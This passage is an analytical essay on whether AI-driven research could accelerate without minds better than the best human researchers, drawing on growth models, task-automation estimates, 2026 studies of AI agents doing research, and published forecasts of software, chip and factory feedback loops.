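Some research tasks may need a quality of thought that no number of weaker researchers can supply. This is probably the most serious objection to an intelligence explosion without better minds. For example, if the agents working on NanoGPT stalled because they had run out of good ideas, adding more copies would not have helped much, since the copies would mostly have had the same ideas.

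### First-year students and a leading researcher

Tadepalli starts by objecting that the growth equation behind most of the debate adds up all research labour into a single number. Suppose a first-year computer science student contributes a hundredth as much to AI research as Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. According to the equation, 101 such students would outdo him. If each student contributes only a millionth as much, it takes just over a million, but some number is always enough. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The students could certainly write more code than Radford, but it is hard to believe they would also choose better research projects.

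By the same arithmetic, enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. If the equation were literally true, a laboratory with enough chips could start an intelligence explosion by running copies of any model that does a little useful research.

But the example shows only how much quality varies among people, so it counts against copies of a machine that falls short of the best researchers, not copies of one that equals them. A thousand copies of Radford would make an extraordinary laboratory, even though none would be better than Radford.

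### Coverage and efficiency

Tadepalli replaces the single number with a range of research tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only some. His model has four main quantities:

- *L* is the number of human researchers.
- α, which he calls capability, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The rest are human-only tasks.
- *X* is machine labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. It equals a fixed stock of inference compute multiplied by efficiency, the output per unit of compute on the tasks that AI can do.
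- σ measures how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others.

He weights tasks by how long they take people, so an α of 0.9 means AI can do the tasks that fill 90% of researchers' hours.

In this model, "capability" (α) means only the share of tasks that AI can do adequately. If AI becomes better than every person at a task it already does, α stays the same, and Tadepalli counts the improvement as a gain in efficiency. So α can rise towards 1 without AI surpassing people at any task.

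If the laboratory divides its people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, its research capacity is

*R* = [α<sup>1/σ</sup>*X*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup>*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

This formula applies as long as machines put more labour into each of their tasks than people put into each of theirs. Otherwise people also work on the automated tasks, and capacity is *L* + *X*. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) also argues that how much AI speeds up research in any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

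Research capacity then takes the place of labour in the growth equation. Suppose that each 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. With λ for duplicated effort and β for the rising difficulty of ideas, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips and a fixed human staff only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Tadepalli calls the left expression the efficiency returns and the right one the capability returns. The efficiency returns are the familiar *r* applied to the cost of running AI.

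Gains in AI's efficiency and in the range of tasks it can do cannot substitute for each other. If AI becomes much more efficient but learns no new tasks, machine labour becomes abundant where it is already useful, and progress comes to depend on how fast people can do the rest. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute as before, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 people and enough compute for the equivalent of 1,000 more can then never do more than 2,000 people's worth of research, however many tasks its machines learn.

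### How fast AI is covering the tasks

The efficiency returns come to 1.07. The capability returns were harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli worked from task length:

1. METR measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that AI completes half the time. This time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
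3. He fits a curve to the lengths of 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.
4. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips rules out.
5. He compares the result with the growth of research staff, using a σ of 0.61.

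Each doubling of cumulative research effort then shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. This increases the maximum amount of research people could do with unlimited machine help by a factor of about 11, or 3.45 doublings, so the capability returns are 3.45.

Both returns are estimated to be above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the capability returns runs from 0.60 to 8.22. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He does not regard the 49% as a probability, but he puts more trust in the finding that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws, which makes efficiency the more likely bottleneck.

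That finding depends heavily on a few tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, whereas a research project can take months. If Tadepalli fits his curve to all the tasks longer than one hour rather than four hours, the capability returns fall to about 1.4. If σ is also 0, the returns fall to about 0.5, and capability becomes the bottleneck.

The assumption that only length makes a task hard is even more doubtful. METR's tasks have a clear scope, and a computer can score them. Epoch AI notes that they omit much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success. If AI has particular trouble with work like this, the share of research it can do will grow more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

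Besides leaving out the compute for experiments, the model cannot describe fully automated research, because its human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. It also doesn't separately represent superhuman judgement, such as an AI's ability to choose research directions better than any person. Other forecasts rely on such judgement, but its omission doesn't matter to someone who thinks it impossible.

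Tadepalli also concedes that the problem of the first-year students still arises within each task, because he assumes that doing a task brilliantly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower price. If choosing what to work on is one of the tasks, enough poor choosers can again replace a good one. He considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, which is reasonable for debugging but less so for choosing projects.

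### If machines match people at every task

Once α reaches 1, research capacity is *L* + *X*, and no human-only work remains to limit it. Capability returns no longer matter. Progress accelerates if efficiency returns are above 1, as they are in 56% of Tadepalli's draws, and if experiments and training runs do not become bottlenecks.

"Matching people" has to mean matching the people who do each task best. Many copies of a machine with an average researcher's judgement may still be worth less than Radford alone. The objection about quality no longer applies once the machine's judgement equals that of the best researchers, because the copies can then do whatever those researchers can.

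A ban on better-than-human minds would not lower Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 by much either. It is based on measurements of how quickly the compute needed for a *fixed* level of performance has fallen, so it does not include any gains from machines becoming better than people.

### If people keep some of the tasks

Suppose instead that α stops rising, so that AI never learns to do a certain share of research. However many copies the laboratory runs, its research capacity cannot exceed

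*L*(1 − α)<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup>.

With a σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times the capacity of the human staff alone if AI can do half the tasks, about 370 times if it can do 90%, and more than 100,000 times if it can do 99%.

| Machine labour compared with the human staff | Capacity if AI can do 50% of tasks | Capacity if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 times | 5.5 times | 68 times |
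| 1,000 times | 5.8 times | about 210 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | about 370 times |

If σ is 0, work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another, and the limits are only 2 times and 10 times. Capacity still rises because people can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. When machines take over half the tasks, this doubles the number of people working on the other half.

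Added research capacity speeds up progress by less than the table suggests, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, a 370-fold increase in capacity makes progress about 35 times as fast, and a sixfold increase makes it about three times as fast. The speed-up also fades, because capacity has stopped growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, progress returns to its starting pace after about ten doublings of efficiency with the 370-fold increase, and after about three with the sixfold increase.

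So a fixed set of human-only tasks rules out acceleration that sustains itself, but a temporary burst could still be dramatic. At 35 times the old pace, a year's worth of progress takes less than 11 days. Whether the burst is that large or barely noticeable depends mostly on α and σ, and nobody has measured σ between human and machine researchers. (The elasticities that Whitfill and Wu estimated are for experiment compute and labour.)

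Economists disagree about how far such bottlenecks would restrain growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which the tasks that are hardest to improve keep growth bounded even when AI helps to produce ideas. It contrasts them with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and three colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli's result agrees with Davidson's that the human-only share never has to reach zero but must keep shrinking quickly.

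Doubts about qualitative superintelligence give no reason to expect that some research tasks will always need humans. People do these tasks now, so they require no more than human-quality intelligence. A machine that could never learn them would fall short of human researchers, which contradicts premise 1. Someone who accepts that machines can equal people should expect these tasks to delay an intelligence explosion, perhaps for a long time, but not to prevent one permanently.

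### If some discoveries are beyond everyone

A limit on the quality of minds might stop progress in a different way, if some improvements to AI are too hard for any human-level mind to ever find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), by two researchers at METR, compares improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks more slowly but can reach higher.

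If *h* is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

*h* e<sup>−(*p* + *q*)</sup> + (1 − *h*) e<sup>−*p*</sup>,

where *p* and *q* are the amounts of human and robot picking. Suppose that people alone would halve the number of remaining apples every month. For the same money, robots pick four times as fast but can reach only 60% of the tree. After one month the robots are ahead, with 44% of the apples left against 50% for the people. After two months they have 40% left and the people have 25%, and from then on further robot work achieves almost nothing.

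One agent can contribute as much as a human researcher while two agents contribute less than two researchers, because the first agent makes most of the discoveries that the second could have made. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that each new generation of agents should bring a one-time jump in progress, after which it makes sense to spend money on people again. In the usual growth models, by contrast, better AI speeds up research permanently.

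Cunningham and Shetty's examples date from the spring of 2026. In one, an agent tried about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Most were minor, such as changes to numerical settings. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, one human idea, a new optimiser called Muon, had cut training time by 21%, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each. They estimate that agents at that time could advance well-studied problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before stalling. Later agents can probably get further, as their model would predict.

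When AI agents find ways to improve AI, the next generation becomes more capable and can find improvements that were previously too difficult. Progress sustains itself if each gain in capability brings enough new improvements within reach to produce a larger gain next time. In terms of time horizons, the length of tasks agents can complete, each doubling must let the agents produce more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities, which nobody knows in advance.

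In the model, human reach is fixed, but robots can grow past it. Someone who denies qualitative superintelligence would limit the robots to the same height. The robots could then pick every apple that people could ever have picked, and progress would end once the only apples left were out of reach for both. Deutsch would say there are no such apples, since he thinks people can explain anything that can be explained.

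Even if some research tasks are beyond any number of copies, AI could improve for a long time before further progress required them. People have found nearly all the improvements made to AI so far, and there is no evidence that they are about to run out of improvements they can find. Even a discovery that would take a brilliant researcher five centuries is within reach, because fast copies could make it much sooner.

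Cunningham and Shetty assume for simplicity that each generation of agents picks every apple it can reach before the next one arrives. Human-level robots would then strip the tree up to human height in a single generation, and the explosion would make one enormous jump and stop. Tadepalli objects that they treat machine labour as abundant. With a limited stock of chips, the picking would take longer, and its pace would again depend on efficiency.

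### Research with and without a score

People can do any task that machines can't yet do, so current evidence can show how much work still requires people, but not whether anything is beyond human minds. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.8 on very different kinds of research, and it did much better when a computer could score the results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct bad behaviour in small language models. The ten kinds of failure included flattering users, making things up and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip and receive a score from benchmarks that measured the failure. The agents posted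 their results to a shared forum so that each could build on the others' findings.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not test it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

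Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it, since some attempts score well by luck. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic or did the research on its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model. But the experiment shows what many cheap attempts can achieve when every attempt gets a score. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

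The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Sharing results seems to have mattered more. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the improvement on flattery fell from 23% to 17% of the possible gain, though they tried this only once.

The agents tended to propose similar methods. On flattery, 98% of their methods were versions of one approach they had found in the literature. One would expect this of copies, but it was partly a habit that instructions could change. When the experimenters accepted only methods that a language model judged novel, the winning methods became more unusual than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks.

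In another test, a model slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 on a general capability index worked on an early, partly trained version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that version's score in a behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The same kind of audit had guided the search, so the score may overstate the improvement. Even so, a model apparently does not have to be more capable than its successor to make useful improvements to it.

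Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that has no automatic score. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional chips for experiments to produce a paper worth publishing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

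The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven project members who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. Both began with sensible ideas that resembled the original researchers' first approaches, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but instead of rethinking their projects, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until little of interest was left.

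A shortage of labour does not explain this, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They could also have launched fresh copies with no knowledge of the failed attempts, but they rarely used copies that way. A developer could force them to, for example by starting fifty projects in different directions and keeping the best. This would work only if something could identify the best project. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

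The study has clear limitations. It covers only two questions, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, and it acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team did not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had restricted, or any system built for research. It repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in about two days and made many of the same mistakes.

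Choosing the question seems to be difficult for agents too. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own questions and produced five finished papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody checked these ratings against human decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has, by its own measurements, reached a goal it set on the way to an automated researcher. People there still set the research priorities.

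All this is consistent with AI already being able to do much of the work of a research project, but not the choosing and judging. How much the choosing and judging limit research depends on how large a part of the work they are and on σ, and a few people with good judgement may be enough to direct a great many machines. If developers learn to score research judgement reliably, they can train and select for it as they now do for code, which might get around the limit.

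### Anthropic's measure of its own research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is the closest thing to a direct measurement of α. In the index, the share of the company's model research that AI leads rose from about 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each kind of task. It released only the totals, not the list of tasks or their ratings, so Tadepalli could not use the index in his calibration.

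If AI could do 26% of research tasks (α), unlimited machine labour could raise research capacity to only about 2.2 times that of the human staff if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.61, and to 1.4 times if it were 0. The true α is probably higher, since people may still lead work that AI could do.

On these figures, the human-only share fell from 99% to 74% in six months, whereas the rate that Tadepalli derives from time horizons would have brought it down to about 28%. Putting the slower rate into his formula, with his other inputs unchanged, reduces the capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. The comparison is rough and covers a short period, and his curve describes only tasks longer than four hours. But the result weakens his conclusion that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

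Work that only humans do is already holding Anthropic back in at least one place. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's bottleneck has moved from writing code to human review, which Anthropic describes as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. AI must still be helping overall, because METR estimated in an independent assessment in October 2026 that the company's pace of progress had about doubled, Globaia reports. METR warned, though, that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

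Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release. Anthropic's list of tasks would be especially useful. The human-only share should keep falling as time horizons grow if the work people still lead is mostly longer versions of tasks AI already does, but it could stop falling well before it reaches zero if that work is mostly choosing questions and judging results.

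## How much could change without better minds

Suppose machines learn to choose research questions and judge results, and their gains in efficiency lead to further gains, but no machine ever thinks qualitatively better than the best human researchers. The best individual thinking would stay about as good as it is now, but the amount of thinking, its speed and its price could change enormously.

### What would grow and what would not

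If efficiency doubles ten times, the same chips can do about a thousand times as much intellectual work in a year. The number of problems solved would rise by less, because the remaining problems are harder.

Suppose that a field has 600 open problems. A hundred of them would each take a good researcher between 1 and 10 years, another hundred between 10 and 100 years, and so on up to a million years. If a year of research costs $100,000 and funders will pay up to $1 million per solution, they can afford to solve the first hundred problems. If the cost then falls a thousandfold, $1 million buys 10,000 years of work, and they can afford to solve the first 400. The number of affordable problems has only quadrupled, but none of the 300 extra solutions required a better mind, and most of them would have taken one person longer than a lifetime.

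A program can also multiply the number of solutions in a narrow field without being a general thinker. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what AlphaFold did in one year. They add that a predicted shape is less informative than an experiment, which also shows how the protein folds and what binds to it.

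Some limits would remain. A problem that no human could solve in any amount of time would stay unsolved. Election forecasts would still face the same uncertainty, and a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take five years.

### A decade of progress every year

Ord points out at the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI research could become dangerously fast even if its progress never accelerated after an initial jump. If human researchers alone would have raised capability along a curve *A*(*t*), a constant tenfold speed-up changes it to *A*(10*t*). The curve keeps its shape and any ceiling stays at the same height, but each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace.

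One danger Ord mentions is a wider gap between the leading developer and a rival a few months behind. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months at the human pace. A company with a six-month lead can then run twice as many researchers per chip as its rival. If both companies start working ten times as fast, a six-month lead amounts to ten doublings, and the leader can run about a thousand times as many per chip as its rival. The two companies' machines could be equally intelligent throughout.

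People and institutions would not speed up to match faster technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries and events of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The first people land on the Moon in 1929, and only about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. They compare this to a century in which technology advanced at its actual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Faster AI advisers might help, but officials would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

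A tenfold speed-up would eventually end if efficiency has a limit. If 40 doublings of efficiency remain, they would take 20 years at the old pace and two at the new one. Without better minds, most further progress would then have to come from more hardware or from using the cheap labour on other problems.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse predict something similar for technology as a whole. They measure technological progress by productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, and assume it normally grows by about 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity rises about 3.5-fold in a century. The same rise in a decade would take growth of about 13% a year.

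They think this is more likely than not once AI contributes as much to research as people do, provided that nobody agrees to slow AI down. In their conservative scenario, research effort then grows ten-million-fold over ten years, which would bring more than three *hundred* years of progress if thinking were the only input. The growth has two sources:

- Better algorithms make running a model of a given quality about 10,000 times cheaper.
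- The stock of chips available for running models grows a thousandfold.

Neither requires any machine to think better than a person, so the forecast depends much less on the quality of machine thinking than one might expect. The forecast does require machines to match people across most of science, a broader condition than matching them at AI research, since an AI that can redesign its own training may still be bad at chemistry.

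The efficiency figure is less secure. If halving the compute needed to run a model takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency, as a note in the same paper suggests, a 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model only 100-fold. With a thousand times as many chips, research effort still grows 100,000-fold. That exceeds MacAskill and Moorhouse's 600-fold requirement for a century of progress in a decade, even after they raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. But if the stock of chips stayed fixed, research effort would grow only 100-fold, which falls short of both. Whether research could speed up this much without better minds therefore depends partly on how far the stock of chips grows and how little compute each copy comes to need.

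The allowance for experiments and equipment is the weakest part of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse model research effort as *C*<sup>0.7</sup>*P*<sup>0.3</sup>, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between *C* and *P* at 1, so more thinking can always make up for missing laboratories. A ten-million-fold rise in *C* alone raises research effort about 80,000-fold. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, more thinking alone could raise effort at most 3.3-fold. After allowing for duplicated work, technology would then advance only about 2.5 times as fast.

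MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect less of a bottleneck. Overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics were delayed by the need to build new machines. Researchers with time to spare could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and plan the rest very carefully. These are good reasons to reject a limit as low as 3.3. But a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, which weakens the point about averages. Progress could also be so uneven, with a century's worth in mathematics and none in medicine, that it would not resemble an ordinary century of progress.

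Their last reason does involve quality. They argue that developers could optimise machines for research in a way that evolution never optimised human brains, and that machines might surpass the best people even in insight and creativity. Someone who denies that better minds are possible will reject this. But in the same passage they also imagine a machine that spends the equivalent of a million years on one new area of mathematics, or masters many sciences at once. These advantages come from speed and memory, which even Deutsch allows that machines could have.

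### From software to chips to factories

AI could also improve its own hardware supply. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data and programs around the model. In the chip technology loop, it takes over the research of companies that design chips and chipmaking machines. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the physical work too, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories.

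| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Months to refit factories, and many more to make the new chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

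Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough, and their estimates don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles. They expect machines to take over the three loops in the order shown. Software is entirely virtual, and AI companies already have the data and can watch their own staff at work. Much of the knowledge in chip-making passes from master to apprentice and would be harder to collect. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% with the software and chip technology loops running together, and at 90% with all three.

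The delays explain why an explosion that needed hardware would begin slowly. A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about once a year, which suggests that doubling the number of chips takes about a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of automated factories that take two years to build an equal number of new ones. If three-quarters of the factories do this, their number doubles about every two and a half years.

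Anyone sceptical about better minds should still worry most about the production loop, because it hardly needs new ideas. Twice as many robots can build robots twice as fast. If they also improve their own design even slightly, or find cheaper ways to build factories, each doubling comes faster than the last until raw materials or energy run short. Good ideas may become harder to find, which would threaten the software loop but matters much less when the work consists of building more of the same. The obstacle is that the robots must first be able to do the work. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they also thought it was improving rapidly.

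### How far the loops could go

The estimate for software starts from a comparison with the brain. Davidson and colleagues suppose that training the first AI as able as the best people takes 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations, while a human being learns with the equivalent of about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching human learning would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement. They guess that a further ten-million-fold might be possible beyond the brain, which gives a factor of a trillion, or about 40 doublings. (Their summary says ten trillion.)

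They expect chip technology to improve perhaps a hundredfold with the current kind of chip and a millionfold as chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase one bit of information. Energy limits chip production, and capturing all of the sun's output from space would allow production to grow another billionfold beyond what is possible on Earth. Together, the three loops could raise effective compute by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup> with energy from Earth, and by 10<sup>32</sup> with all the energy of the sun.

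Davidson and colleagues translate the software gain into about four jumps in capability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A sceptic would have to reject that translation for any jump past the best human minds. But a developer could use the same gains to run more copies. Even if a trillionfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of a million, a laboratory with enough chips for 10,000 machine researchers could eventually run 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. None would need to be better than the best human researcher.

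How quickly software could get there depends on the first jump in speed and on *r*, the returns to research effort. Suppose efficiency would have doubled in six months without automation, and automation makes research ten times as fast. If *r* is 1.2 and λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, is 0.6, the simple growth equation gives all 40 doublings in about eight months. If *r* is 0.8, the first ten doublings take ten months, but all 40 take 29 years. The eight-month figure is too short, because its last doubling would take about a day and a large training run takes months. Davidson and colleagues still think daily doublings are conceivable as a theoretical maximum, since developers can test some improvements to finished models within a day. Once those improvements ran out, training time would limit progress.

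In 2025, Davidson and Houlden ran a simulation that accounted for uncertainty in all of these quantities. They concluded that a software explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten. Both figures measure progress at recent rates, which reflect improvements in chips as well as software, so this would be a large acceleration from software alone. It would still be far less extreme than in stories where an AI transforms itself over a weekend.

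The result in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* depends on the limits to software, which nobody has measured. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors explains that the estimates of these limits came mostly from asking people how far efficiency might exceed the brain's and having others review the answers. He agrees that the simulation's range was too narrow and that a wider one would make really dramatic explosions more likely. Widening the range at both ends would also make an early stop more likely.

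If software improvement stopped early, the other feedback loops could still follow. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which a rapid software explosion improves efficiency about a thousandfold and then slows down, and growth resumes later as machines take over chip-making. They consider this about as plausible as a gradual explosion or a continuous rapid one. A software explosion would give more power to whoever already owns the most chips, probably a few American companies, whereas one that needed factories, mines and power stations would involve many more countries.

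### Growth as history's normal course

Hanson, the economist who questioned Yudkowsky's four-year series, sees much of this as an extension of what has already happened. In a reply to Chalmers, he agrees that mental capacities will increase vastly within centuries, but he thinks historical trends are enough to predict this. People have accumulated useful innovations for a very long time, first in their genes and later in their culture and surroundings. He argues that the total capacity of a civilisation matters more than that of one isolated mind for ends such as curing diseases or abolishing poverty.

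Growth has also sped up before. By Hanson's estimates, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every 1,000 years after they began farming. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years. If another change of era sped up growth by as much as either of the last two, the economy would double every two or three months. Hanson thinks such an era, if it is coming, should begin within about a century.

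Hanson is right that civilisation can become far more capable without individual brains improving to match, and this makes a large rise in total capacity less extraordinary than Good's chain of ever more intelligent machines. But two earlier changes of era are very little evidence for a third, and they give no reason to expect that AI research in particular will cause it. The word "within" also covers very different paces of change. An economy that keeps doubling every 15 years grows about 10,000-fold in two centuries without any sudden acceleration. That might satisfy Hanson's reading of Chalmers, but it would not compress years of AI progress into months.

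### When one ability runs ahead of the rest

Very large gains in efficiency might leave machines poor at many things. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. For example, a quantity and its logarithm are similar. Efficiency and general ability may not be similar, in which case efficiency could grow without limit while general ability levelled off.

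For example, a system that makes one mistake in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that makes one mistake in 10,000 is 99.99% reliable. The second system completes a hundred times as many tasks between mistakes on average, but its reliability is less than one percentage point higher. If a system stopped making mistakes altogether, even with nothing else about it changed, its average number of tasks between mistakes would become infinite, while its reliability would only rise to 100%.

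Ord thinks METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. A system that perfectly completed routine computer tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be unable to learn from a few examples, keep learning on the job or think creatively. A system's time horizon could therefore lengthen rapidly while it remained much worse than people at other things.

Efficiency may have the same weakness if progress levels off on work that a computer can't score, as Ord thinks possible. A billion copies could not improve legal advice or historical judgement by trial and error without a way to tell good work from bad. Ord also points out that the training data may lack much useful knowledge, especially knowledge that people never put into words, and more compute would not supply it.

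This matters more for the century-in-a-decade argument than for the software loop. AI research is unusually easy to score, at least when the aim is to do the same work with less computation. Machines might therefore automate most of it and make themselves vastly cheaper to run while remaining mediocre at medicine or engineering. AI progress would then accelerate enormously, but most of the century's worth of technological progress would not happen. Developers could use some of the cheap AI labour to collect data and build tests for other fields, though people might still have to judge whether the tests measured the right thing.

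### Whether ordinary minds could build better ones

Bostrom would regard a world of many fast, human-level minds as temporary, because he thought such minds would eventually work out how to build better ones.

Chalmers argues that human-level AI would soon lead to something more intelligent if its makers had used an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. He thinks machine learning is probably extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain is not extendible, but fast or numerous emulated brains could research other methods, and so create a greater intelligence much sooner than people could by themselves.

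The efficiency loop, if it works, weakens practical doubts about better minds, though not necessarily doubts that they are possible at all. Suppose a sceptic thinks better minds are possible but so hard to design that human researchers would need 300 years. If machine researchers made the work 100 times as fast, it would take three years. A sceptic who accepts that speed-up has no good reason to still expect a 300-year wait, unless the work consists mostly of experiments that can't go any faster.

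Someone who thinks better minds are impossible can consistently reject the step. If Deutsch is right that human minds can already explain anything that can be explained, a billion machines could search for a better kind of mind for a million years and find only faster ones with more memory. Their failure would be some evidence for his view, and much stronger evidence than any available now. It would not slow their other research, apart from the effort wasted on the search.

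Chalmers also adds better minds to the four-year series, so that each machine builds a successor that is 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast. A sceptic can consistently reject the 10% gain in intelligence and accept the doubling of speed. The machines would then never have an idea beyond the reach of the best human thinkers, but how much they could do in a year would still depend on the length of their research cycles, the supply of chips and the limits of efficiency.
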